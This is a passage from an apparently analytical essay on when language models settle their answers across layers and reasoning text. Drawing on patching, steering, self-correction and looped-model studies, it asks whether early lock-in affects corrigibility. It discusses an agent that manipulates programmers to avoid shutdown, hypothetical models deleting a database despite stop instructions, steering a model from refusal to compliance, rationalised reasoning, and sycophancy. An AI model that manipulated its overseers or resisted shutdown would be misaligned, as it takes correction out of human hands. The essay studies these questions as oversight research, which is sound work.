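The entropy of the final output, a measure of its uncertainty, rose from about 0.05 to a peak of 1.4 in between, at layers 22 and 23, and then settled at about 0.2. An entropy of 1.4 is equivalent to a choice among about four equally likely tokens (e^1.4 ≈ 4). Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the spike as the point where the model has abandoned one answer and not yet committed to the other.

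Each point on the curve comes from a separate pass, patched at a different layer, and gives the entropy of that pass's final output. The curve therefore doesn't show an ordinary pass becoming uncertain at layer 22. Any patch that moves the margin about halfway will leave the two options nearly equally likely, and an exact tie between two tokens has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Patching in the opposite direction gave a peak of about 0.7, which is consistent with such a tie. The curve's peak of 1.4 is too high for a tie between two options, so other tokens must have gained probability too. The half-changed state may be one the model never reaches without patching.

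The layer of the switch is also weak evidence of when the choice becomes fixed, because patching still worked after layer 24. Before layer 20, the effect of the deadline hadn't yet reached the last position, so there was little to transfer. The switch marks when that information arrives. These results come from one pair of prompts.

Steering the same model gave a different pattern across layers than patching did. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector for long-term thinking and tested it on 20 other prompts. It worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it raised the odds of the long-term option up to 3.4-fold, and was much weaker from layer 23. Replacing the whole vector therefore became fully effective at about the depth where adding a smaller one started to fail. The steering results alone don't establish that the preference was fixed after layer 22, since a larger edit could still reverse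 it. Steering may have weakened partly because the added vector had a fixed length while the residual stream grew.

### Changing the task instead of the answer

An intervention that changes what the model is trying to do may have to come much earlier. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave models five worked examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", and then a new word. They replaced the vectors at the examples with averages from a different task and checked whether the models performed that task on the new word.

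In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the intervention worked in up to 96% of trials at layer 8. The effect dropped sharply by layer 12 and was close to zero by layer 16. In all four models tested, the intervention worked best at about 30% of the model's depth. Cheng and Zhang describe a window in which the model settles on a task, after which the task becomes "immutable".

The 96% comes from a favourable pair of tasks, in which one task was to write a word in capitals and the other was to repeat it. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Success depended on whether the two tasks had answers of a similar form. Even adding a full stop to the capitalised word reduced the success rate to zero, which suggests that the vectors carry a template for the output more than an abstract idea of the task.

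The window's location is also uncertain. Cheng and Zhang list layers 8, 12, 14 and 16 for this intervention, so layer 8 was the earliest they tried, and an earlier one might have worked just as well.

An intervention that gives the model a new task should have to come early, because the model still needs layers in which to apply that task to the new word. Pushing the model towards a particular answer can work near the end of the pass, since it leaves almost nothing to compute. The 30% figure is for the first kind of intervention and the late peaks in Li and colleagues' experiment are for the second, so the two results don't conflict.

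Cheng and Zhang also tried replacing the vector at one position at a time, at every layer, and never transferred a task. A simple classifier could always identify the task from the vector at the last example, yet setting that vector to zero at layer 14 didn't hurt performance, presumably because the other examples carried the same information. But they replaced vectors only at the end of the last example and the start of the new word, not at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The experiment therefore can't show that the answer could no longer be changed after layer 16.

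## Revising an answer over several passes

Patching and steering can change an answer before the model prints it. Once a token is in the text, the model can revise it only by writing more. This can use more computation than a single pass allows, but it can't change anything the model has already computed.

### What a new token adds

Each time a model writes a token, it runs through all its layers again at a new position. Early layers can then use some of what later layers computed in the previous pass. For example, if layer 20 helps select a word, that word enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens before answering can chain together up to 3,200 layers of computation.

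The new position can also read the vectors at earlier positions, but only from the same layer. Attention in layer 12, for example, reads those vectors as they were when they entered layer 12. The first 30 layers at the new position therefore cannot read a result that first appears in the output of layer 30, unless the model has written it in its output.

The written text holds little information about each pass, though. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and "Chicago" is the same word whether it outscored "Springfield" by 0.1 or 10.

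Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, show how much a model may depend on such a record. Their task resembles the rats' click task. Seven models received letters one at a time, one per turn of a conversation, and then had to name which of two target letters had appeared more often. A running count solves the task:

z(i) = z(i − 1) + x(i)

Here x(i) is +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. The vectors at each turn could in principle hold a running count and update it without the model writing anything.

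When the models answered directly, they did little better than guessing, and the last few letters influenced the answer far more than the rest. When they wrote out their reasoning first, they did better and gave all the letters nearly equal weight. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models went through the letters again, wrote down counts, and attended partly to those counts when giving the final answer. The reasoning grew much more when there were more letters to recount than when the two counts were closer, unlike an accumulator with a bound, which takes longer when the evidence is weak.

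### Why earlier states stay fixed

Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Illinois is" and Chicago leads Springfield by 0.4 in logits at the last layer, or odds of about three to two. The model prints "Chicago", then continues with "Wait, it is". At the second "is", the model computes the margin from scratch, and that margin determines the next city. Suppose the question and the facts the model has retrieved now favour Springfield by 1.0, while the printed word "Chicago" favours Chicago by 0.6. Springfield leads by 0.4, so the model prints it. If the printed word had favoured Chicago by 1.5, the model would have repeated "Chicago".

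Chicago still leads by 0.4 at the first "is", and later passes can't change that. The model has produced a second answer at a new position, and later tokens can attend to both answers.

The example assumes that the model writes "wait". Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error without that prompt. In one item, the question is 1 + 1 and the text already contains the answer 3. Tsui placed the error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and kept everything else the same. A model corrected the error in the user's message and briefly explained the arithmetic, but when the same error was in its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it.

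Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 90% of the user's errors but only 32% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.32/0.90, or 64%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "Wait" doesn't supply the correction, so these models were already able to correct many of the errors they had left in place. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so this result doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

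Tsui had also planted the errors. When Tsui instead presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. So models may be unable to recognize most natural errors, whoever appears to have made them.

When a model has the knowledge it needs, training seems to determine whether the model uses it. In five common datasets for training ordinary chat models, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In one dataset of text from reasoning models, the median example contained 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

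### Choices that exist before the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. If a model has already chosen its answer when it starts writing, the working may do little to shape that choice.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early choices when a model decides whether to call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or reply without one. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the entries in one internal vector, to predict that decision from the last position before the reasoning. They tested two reasoning models on two benchmarks.

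They scored the probe by AUROC, which measures how often it ranks a random case that ends in a tool call above a random one that doesn't. The score was above 0.90 in all four tests and above 0.95 in three. Accuracy dipped at about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The first and last readings agreed in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the choice changed during the reasoning or the early reading was wrong.

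A probe can also predict whether a model will call a tool without detecting a choice, because it may only be detecting whether the prompt offers a suitable tool, which is itself a good predictor. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also steered the models by adding or subtracting the difference between the average vectors for the two decisions. According to their abstract, this flipped 7–79% of decisions. The table gives the results at full steering strength with reasoning switched on.

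| Model | Benchmark | From tool call to none | From none to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The written reasoning was often a rationalization of the new decision. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it justified setting the volume to 100. A vector of similar length from an unrelated task flipped no decisions, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

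This is weaker evidence for an early decision than it looks, because the researchers added the vector while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote. On When2Call, steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decision far more often with reasoning than without it (49% against 18% in one direction, 62% against 29% in the other). This gap makes more sense if each extra token gives the vector another chance to change the decision than if the decision was already settled when the reasoning began.

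*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a similar experiment on questions with two possible answers, using five instruction-tuned models that had no reinforcement training in long reasoning. Before any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69–0.88 on logic puzzles, where writing out the steps generally helped most. Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along a random direction of the same length.

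In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the same steering had a negligible effect compared with the random direction, even on the one task where the probe scored above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out most of their answer in the text and depend more on the tokens they have written.

That may be right, but it rests on one model. Esakkiraja and colleagues successfully steered two other reasoning models. They left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units, and they believed it needed a different technique. So the failure to steer it might come from the method.

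Cox and colleagues' best evidence on whether early answers stay open comes from editing the model's reasoning. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases. Inserting a subtly wrong version of the reasoning changed answers much more often, and in 52–78% of cases on a task about spotting anachronisms. Those models didn't need the reasoning to reach their answer, yet they followed a misleading version of it. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly", which, in the terms used for rats and people, means the model had made a choice but hadn't committed to it.

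### Where in the text an answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point at which the reasoning text stops changing the answer. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Let p(i) be the probability of its leading answer after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, p(i) − p(i − 1).

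On a set of maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B's largest rise was typically 4.6 times its second largest, which suggests that the change is abrupt. The comparison is needed because every trace has a largest rise, just as every model has a largest drop in rank at some layer. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS's reasoning but only 13–23% of the way through Gemma 4's, which fits the suggestion that GPT-OSS decides more within the text. Both ranges exclude traces where the model was already right without reasoning or gained little confidence from it.

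After the boundary, the models kept writing "wait" and rechecking their work, but the answer rarely changed. Other studies have also found that much of this text doesn't revise the answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, but around 87% of the time they proposed only one distinct answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) finds that in about half of multiple-choice examples, the answer never changes during the reasoning. Li and colleagues found across nine models that the text often continues after the answer has formed internally.

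Real reversals occur before the boundary. In a good share of GPT-OSS's traces, the model first guessed an answer that it later dropped. It gave these early guesses an average probability of 0.69, and traces with such a guess were more than twice as long as those without.

To see whether later text matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition maths problems.

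| Numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison somewhat understates the effect of the later text, because changes there left the sound reasoning before the boundary in place, while the other test kept only the damaged part. Even so, wrong numbers after the boundary changed 28% of answers when they made up half of the total. Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. That describes the text the model ordinarily writes, but it doesn't mean that the model would ignore any text placed there.

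Reasoning can also create an error. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracks questions that models with image input answered wrong. On average, the right option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, but the wrong one led after the first quarter of the text and stayed ahead. Because only questions with wrong final answers were chosen, the wrong option had to win in the end, but it didn't have to start behind.

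Writing out reasoning can also reduce the influence of a user's opinion, which enters the computation before the model favors any answer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that models answered correctly on their own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Qwen-2.5-7B adopted the suggestion 38% of the time when it answered directly, but only 8% of the time when it reasoned first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 51% to 25%, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 8% to 17%. In three open models, tuned-lens readings taken at intervals through the reasoning showed the preferred answer shifting, so the preference at the first token didn't determine the final answer.

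### How a model treats its own first answer

Once an answer is in the text, it can affect the next one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using a two-turn experiment partly inspired by Resulaj and colleagues' work on changes of mind.

In the first turn, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the scores of the two options. In the second turn, it received a message from an invented adviser, described as another model with an accuracy of 50–100%, then gave a final answer. The researchers controlled whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or offered nothing. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

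People remember their choices, so no experiment can hide a first answer from them in this way. The edit removes the model's choice completely, because in the second turn the model computes everything after that point from the edited text.

Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Under opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer without opposing advice. Some of the changes to hidden answers are noise, because the model drew its answers at random from its probabilities. The averages imply that it switched in up to about 12% of cases with a hidden answer and no advice.

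Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave the model no new information about the city. To check whether the model was just copying the answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own, so it was still using the question.

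The effect depended on whom the prompt credited with the answer. When it attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed the answer about as often as when it was hidden (33.2% against 31.3%). The blind spot Tsui found likewise depends on whether the error appears in the model's turn or the user's. Gemma corrected a false answer far more readily than Tsui's models did, perhaps because Kumaran and colleagues explicitly invited it to reconsider and sometimes gave it opposing advice, while Tsui's models had only their own text to continue.

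### How a model weighs opposing advice

To judge the response to advice, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal observer. Let p be the confidence in the first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p = 0.75 and a = 0.70, this is 0.56, so the ideal observer is less sure but keeps its answer. In general it switches only when a is greater than p, that is, when the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence. Gemma switched much more readily when its first answer was hidden:

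| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the adviser is right half the time on questions with two options, so its advice provides no information. Gemma still usually followed the advice unless its own confidence was above 0.77.

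Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. Part of this difference arises because confidence can't go above 1. In the example above, supporting advice should raise confidence from 0.75 to 0.875, so even a rise to 1 would be only twice the correct size. The measured ratio of 1.095 is still well below that limit.

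People share the first tendency, to stick with a choice once they have made it. The second, giving opposing advice too much weight, is the reverse of the human confirmation bias that Rollwage and colleagues found, in which confident people gave contrary evidence less weight. Even when Gemma could see its first answer, it overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 2.0, after the researchers adjusted for the confidence boost from seeing that answer. So a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed, because seeing its own answer raises its confidence and a contrary opinion then lowers it too far.

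The comparison is imperfect because the people saw moving dots while Gemma read another model's verdict. People might also treat a dissenting adviser differently from a contrary image. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training models to please users may have made them too deferential. GPT-4o showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence.

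### Whether a second attempt helps

Early results on self-correction were discouraging. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when asked to correct themselves without outside feedback. Critics pointed out that some earlier successes relied on telling the model which of its answers were wrong.

By 2026, results on self-correction depended on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their own answers with no outside help. The gains were largest on logical formulas, where the model has to find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy every condition. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. A second attempt removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's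 accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%.

On harder academic and reasoning questions, corrections and new errors often nearly cancelled out. On one multiple-choice set, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed another 13.25% from right to wrong. In a word game with no single right answer, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and did worse.

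Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and found that an automatic second attempt lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. A simple identity explains how a model can correct a large share of its errors and still lose accuracy. Let q be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

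change in accuracy = (1 − q)R − qH

Revision raises accuracy only if q, the share of first answers that are correct, is below R / (R + H), where R is the share of errors repaired and H is the share of correct answers spoiled. At a given repair rate, a model with more accurate first answers must therefore spoil a smaller share of its correct answers. On the reading task, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its errors and spoiled 5.4% of its correct answers, so its break-even point was about 87%. Its first answers were 89% correct, so revision lowered its accuracy slightly, with 122 repairs and 159 new errors.

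Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on the maths problems, with 381 repairs and 44 new errors. But only 17.4% of its first answers were right, so the gain may have come more from a second chance to work the problem out than from spotting mistakes. Wording also matters, since stronger encouragement to switch produced more new errors than repairs in a separate test on the reading task.

Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes this as the reason that, in its reported results, weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6–1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The comparison included so few models that other differences between them could explain the gap.

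### Models that repeat their layers

Looped models get extra computation without writing extra text by running the same block of layers several times before outputting a token. An early layer in the block can therefore use what a later layer computed on the previous loop, and each loop also updates the vectors at earlier positions. This weakens both limits on revision in an ordinary model. If the model changes its answer between loops, the change doesn't appear in the text.

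Whether the extra loops can still change an answer depends on what they do to the model's internal state. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on maths problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state on the 128th loop. Three of the four quickly settled into a fixed cycle, in which each layer produced nearly the same output on every loop. Once a model has settled, further loops are unlikely to change its answer.

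These three models receive the input again at the start of every loop. In simplified form, the state x changes by

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B e + further terms

where e is the input. If the matrix A shrinks the old state, any disturbance fades. In a looped version of Llama, the long-run factor was 0.48 per loop, so if the further terms are ignored, only about 3% of a disturbance is left after five loops. This resembles self-repair, but it needs no separate component to compensate for the damage.

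A settled state may still respond to new evidence, however. Without the further terms, the fixed point satisfies x = A x + B e, so it depends on e but not on the starting state. Changing the input after the model has settled would therefore move the state to a new fixed point, provided enough loops remained. A committed rat, by contrast, keeps its choice while the clicks continue. The further terms could create several fixed points, and a large enough push might then move the state permanently from one to another.

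The fourth model, Ouro, receives the input only once, and its internal state never settled, even over 128 loops. This is weak evidence that it was still revising its answer. Blayney and colleagues found that models with unstable states don't work reliably beyond the number of loops used in training, so the continued movement may be drift. The distances they measured are also between internal states, and a state can change a lot without changing the most probable answer.

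## What early lock-in means for steering and corrigibility

Jacopin concludes that a model that settles irrevocably on an answer in its early layers is harder to redirect than one that uses its full depth to reach an answer. The evidence that early commitments are irrevocable is weak, and it covers only rhymes and factual recall in two small models. Even if those two don't lock in early, another model might, and it remains an open question whether that model would be harder to correct.

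### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The system must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

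A system that pursues a goal can usually achieve more of its goal by staying switched on, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. "Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) models this problem with an agent that acts twice. After the first action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent then acts again. The obvious design rewards the agent for pursuing its normal goal if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does.

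Suppose an agent gets 10 points for its normal goal and 2 for shutting down, and its programmers press the shutdown button half the time. If it leaves them alone, it averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If it can give up one point of its goal to mislead them into pressing the button only 10% of the time, it averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it misleads them. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent averages 15 by leaving them alone and 18.9 by giving up one point to provoke them into pressing the button 90% of the time. Neither kind of manipulation raises the agent's average if shutdown is worth exactly 10, but Soares and colleagues couldn't show that any proposal they examined met all their requirements.

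In every version of this example, the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button. It is incorrigible because of what it does beforehand, so a system can respond perfectly to a last-minute correction and still not meet the definition of corrigibility.

Researchers still use this definition. Nayebi (2026) restates the requirements of Soares and colleagues and describes corrigibility as staying open to correction, shutdown or modification. In October 2026, OpenAI added a section on corrigibility to its Model Spec, the public description of how its GPT models should behave. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), models must actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should report any disagreement with the decisions people make. They must also obey orders to pause or stop, and must not put their own judgement above a legitimate decision,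 even when they are confident, according to a report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its released models don't yet fully follow it.

Corrigibility concerns how a system behaves over many actions. A single forward pass produces one token, so the layer at which a model settles on that token can account for at most a small part of its corrigibility.

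### The argument from lock-in

The argument that early lock-in makes a model less correctable has three premises:

1. The model settles its choice at some layer.
2. No later layer reverses that choice.
3. Some corrections can act only after that layer.

If all three are true, those corrections fail.

Stabilisation depth measures when later layers stop reversing a choice in an ordinary pass. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that they won't reverse it even when someone applies a correction. In the invented 40-layer model, the answer stabilised at layer 18, but a small push after layer 32 could still overturn it.

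Even the weaker claim is false for many prompts, since Llama-3.1-8B sometimes changed its answer letter late in the forward pass on QASC. Li and colleagues' late interventions are evidence against the stronger claim, though some of the changes they produced were probably just damaged text.

Few corrections fit the premise about late corrections, because an instruction in the prompt is present from the first layer. Its meaning could still reach the last position too late if the model needs many layers to work it out. "Do not delete any files" needs little interpretation, but "Do not delete anything the sender of the first email would want to keep" requires the model to identify the sender and work out what that person wants. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy, at least, the user's opinion reached the last position in time to influence the choice.

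If a message telling the model to stop arrives between two tokens, the next forward pass includes it from the first layer. If the model continues anyway, it computed that response in the new pass. Many chat systems also hold a user's message until the model finishes its turn, but the surrounding software causes that delay, not the model's layers.

Steering and other interventions within a forward pass can come too late to change the output, but an engineer can usually intervene at an earlier layer. The clearest exception is when a monitor must read a late layer to determine whether to steer the same pass. Even then, the software that picks the token can withhold it.

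### Where the argument is strongest

Some tokens have effects that nobody can undo. Suppose a model is writing a command to delete a database, and the software runs the command as soon as the model outputs the token that ends the line. A message that arrives after that token can't prevent the deletion.

Early lock-in would leave less time to intervene during that last pass. If the pass takes 40 milliseconds, one for each of 40 layers, the model's choice can still change for 12 milliseconds if it locks in at layer 12 and for 34 if it locks in at layer 34. A person couldn't react that fast, but an automated monitor could. Early lock-in would, however, give the monitor more time to block the command once the choice is settled, because it could read that choice 28 milliseconds before the pass ends instead of 6.

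A check on the finished command does the same job without reading any layer. Commands usually take many tokens, so the software can also see most of the command before the last pass begins. The danger in this case comes mainly from running the command without a check, because deleting the database does the same damage whether the model chose the command in an early layer or the last one.

An early choice can also shape all the text that follows. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models to a different decision, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when it could see that answer.

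A correction that would have worked early in a task could fail later if each step the model writes adds to the lead that continuing has over stopping. In a made-up example, the lead starts at 1, each step adds 0.5, and a request to stop subtracts 5. The request works after seven steps, when the lead is 4.5, but fails after nine, when it is 5.5.

I think this is the more serious version of the worry, but it doesn't depend on layers, because the text would build up in the same way even if the model chose every token in its last layer. More layers in which to reconsider wouldn't necessarily help, but making the request earlier would. Hiding some of the model's own text from it, as Kumaran and colleagues did, might also help.

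### An early-settling and a late-settling model

We can separate these effects by comparing two hypothetical 40-layer models, each choosing between "delete" and "stop". One settles at layer 12 and the other at layer 34. To make the argument as strong as possible, we assume that lock-in is absolute, so layers after the settling layer can't affect the choice. Without a correction, "delete" leads by 3 at the settling layer in both models.

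Suppose first that the prompt contains an instruction not to delete anything. Attention brings its effect to the last position over layers 9 to 16, and each of these layers reduces the lead of "delete" over "stop" by 0.5. The early model settles after four of these layers, when "delete" still leads by 1. The late model receives the effect of all eight, so "stop" leads by 1. If the same instruction has its full effect by layer 12, both models stop.

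If the instruction is replaced with an internal push worth 4 towards "stop", and each later layer shrinks that push by 10%, the push's effect depends on where it is applied. A push at layer 10 is still worth 4 × 0.9², or 3.24, when the early model settles at layer 12, which is enough. Only about 0.3 is left when the late model settles at layer 34. A push at layer 32 is too late to affect the early model, but it is still worth 3.24 when the late model settles, which is enough.

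Finally, suppose a person writes "stop" between two actions. The message is short and explicit, and by layer 8 it has reduced the lead by 5.

| Correction | Model that settles at layer 12 | Model that settles at layer 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, takes effect over layers 9–16 | Deletes | Stops |
| Same instruction, full effect by layer 12 | Stops | Stops |
| Internal push worth 4 at layer 10 | Stops | Deletes |
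| Internal push worth 4 at layer 32 | Deletes | Stops |
| "Stop" before the deletion | Stops | Stops |
| "Stop" after the deletion | Too late | Too late |

Steering works within a three-layer window in each model, layers 10 to 12 in the model that locks in early and layers 32 to 34 in the one that locks in late. An engineer who has located each window can steer both models equally well. The early model is easier to steer at layer 10, and does worse only when an instruction takes many layers to process or an intervention comes late.

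The instruction that arrives too late is the best remaining case for the argument. The same problem would affect messages sent between actions if they were as hard to interpret, because the early model would settle at layer 12 again in every new pass. Letting the model write out its reasoning before acting could help, since it could interpret the instruction in one pass and use the written result in the next. The failure would also differ from the resistance that Soares and colleagues had in mind, because the database would be lost without the model protecting its goal or deceiving anyone.

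### When lock-in protects a good choice

The same mechanism can protect a refusal. Suppose the early model has refused to help with a dangerous request, and "refuse" leads "comply" by 3 at layer 12. Someone with access to the model's internal vectors then adds a push of 4 towards "comply" at layer 20. Under absolute lock-in, the model still refuses. The late model also refuses, because the push shrinks to about 0.9 by layer 34, but the same push at layer 32 would make it comply.

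Jacopin's finding that two models absorbed most of a small push during factual recall is the closest evidence for this kind of protection. But it concerns factual answers rather than refusals, and larger pushes got through. Lock-in would also do little against most attempts to talk a model out of a refusal, because these are in the prompt, and so present from the first layer, like any legitimate instruction.

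OpenAI's new section concerns legitimate decisions by people with the authority to make them. Corrigibility doesn't require a model to give way to everyone. Gemma's tendency to overreact to any adviser who disagreed with it would be a poor substitute for corrigibility, because the next user could undo an authorised person's corrections.

A model has to work out who is asking and whether they are authorised if it is to respond to authorised corrections and resist the rest. If it settles on a response before then, it will treat both kinds of request alike. A model that settles later has more layers in which to do this, but it may not use them well. For some requests, a firm refusal may be right whoever is asking, and settling early would then do no harm.

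### Where to steer

Engineers often steer at the layer where a probe or lens reads a concept most clearly. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using three models that take text, sound and images. At each layer, they measured how accurately a probe could read an emotion and how much adding the emotion's direction changed the emotion in the model's writing, as scored by a separate classifier. The best layers for reading and steering were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart in the three models. Steering worked best at an earlier layer than reading in two models and at a later layer in the third.

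They set each push to 12% of the length of the vector it changed, which makes the layers easier to compare. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 27, pushes towards joy had these effects:

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 27, the probe's best layer | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | −0.10 |

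Wang and colleagues describe a 26-fold gap, but that compares pushes at four layers with a push at one. A push at layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of a push at layer 27. Neither ratio is precise, because the effect at layer 27 may be zero and the confidence interval at layer 18 just includes zero. Layer 18 was also the best single layer for joy in a separate sweep over all the layers, which used more samples.

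The paper attributes the failure of steering at layer 27 to the model having already committed to an output. But layer 27 is the last layer, so no later layer can amplify a change made there, and attention can't carry it to later tokens. Steering there could fail even if the model hadn't committed to anything. Under the logit lens, the emotion word first entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23, after the effect of steering had peaked, so an engineer who waited for the word to appear would have steered too late for the best effect.

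The paper recommends steering about 50–75% of the way through a model. That range is a reasonable place to start searching for layers to steer, but the search is still necessary. The paper's own four-layer method had no clear effect in the third model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, even though it used layers in and around that range.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found that steering worked best at much earlier layers in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For recognising high-stakes situations, a probe worked best at layer 20 and steering at layers 6 to 10. For sycophancy, the probe worked best at layer 19 and steering again at layers 6 to 10. The best layers for probing and steering overlapped only for deception, at layer 12 for the probe and layers 11 to 15 for steering.

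The difference may come partly from what they measured. They steered the tokens of a conversation and then asked the model whether the behaviour was present in it. Information from the steered tokens had to reach the last position, where the model answered, through attention. Steering at layers after this transfer would have had little effect, so the test favours early layers. Wang and colleagues instead steered the tokens the model was writing and scored the text.

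### What a steering test should report

Bajwa and Poesio measured the size of a push in a natural unit. A strength of 1 moves the average internal vector for conversations without the behaviour onto the average for conversations with it. They measured the effect on the model's verdict as

effect = (steered − without) / (with − without)

where each term is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A value of 1 means that steering made the model judge conversations without the behaviour as if they had it.

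Changing a model's verdict about a conversation didn't reliably change what it wrote. In one set of real conversations, a push of strength 2 towards "high stakes" had an effect of 1.34 on the verdict, but raised the replies' score only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale of how strongly they showed the behaviour. On maths questions, a push of strength 1 towards sycophancy raised the replies' score from about 1 to 9.42, but moved the model's verdict in the opposite direction. Those replies scored only 4.17 out of 10 for coherence, so some of the apparent sycophancy may have been damage from the push.

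The steering experiments used layers chosen for their effect on the verdict, which may not be the best layers for changing behaviour. They also tested steering only on examples that lacked the behaviour. A safety team would more often want to remove existing deception or sycophancy, which needs a separate test.

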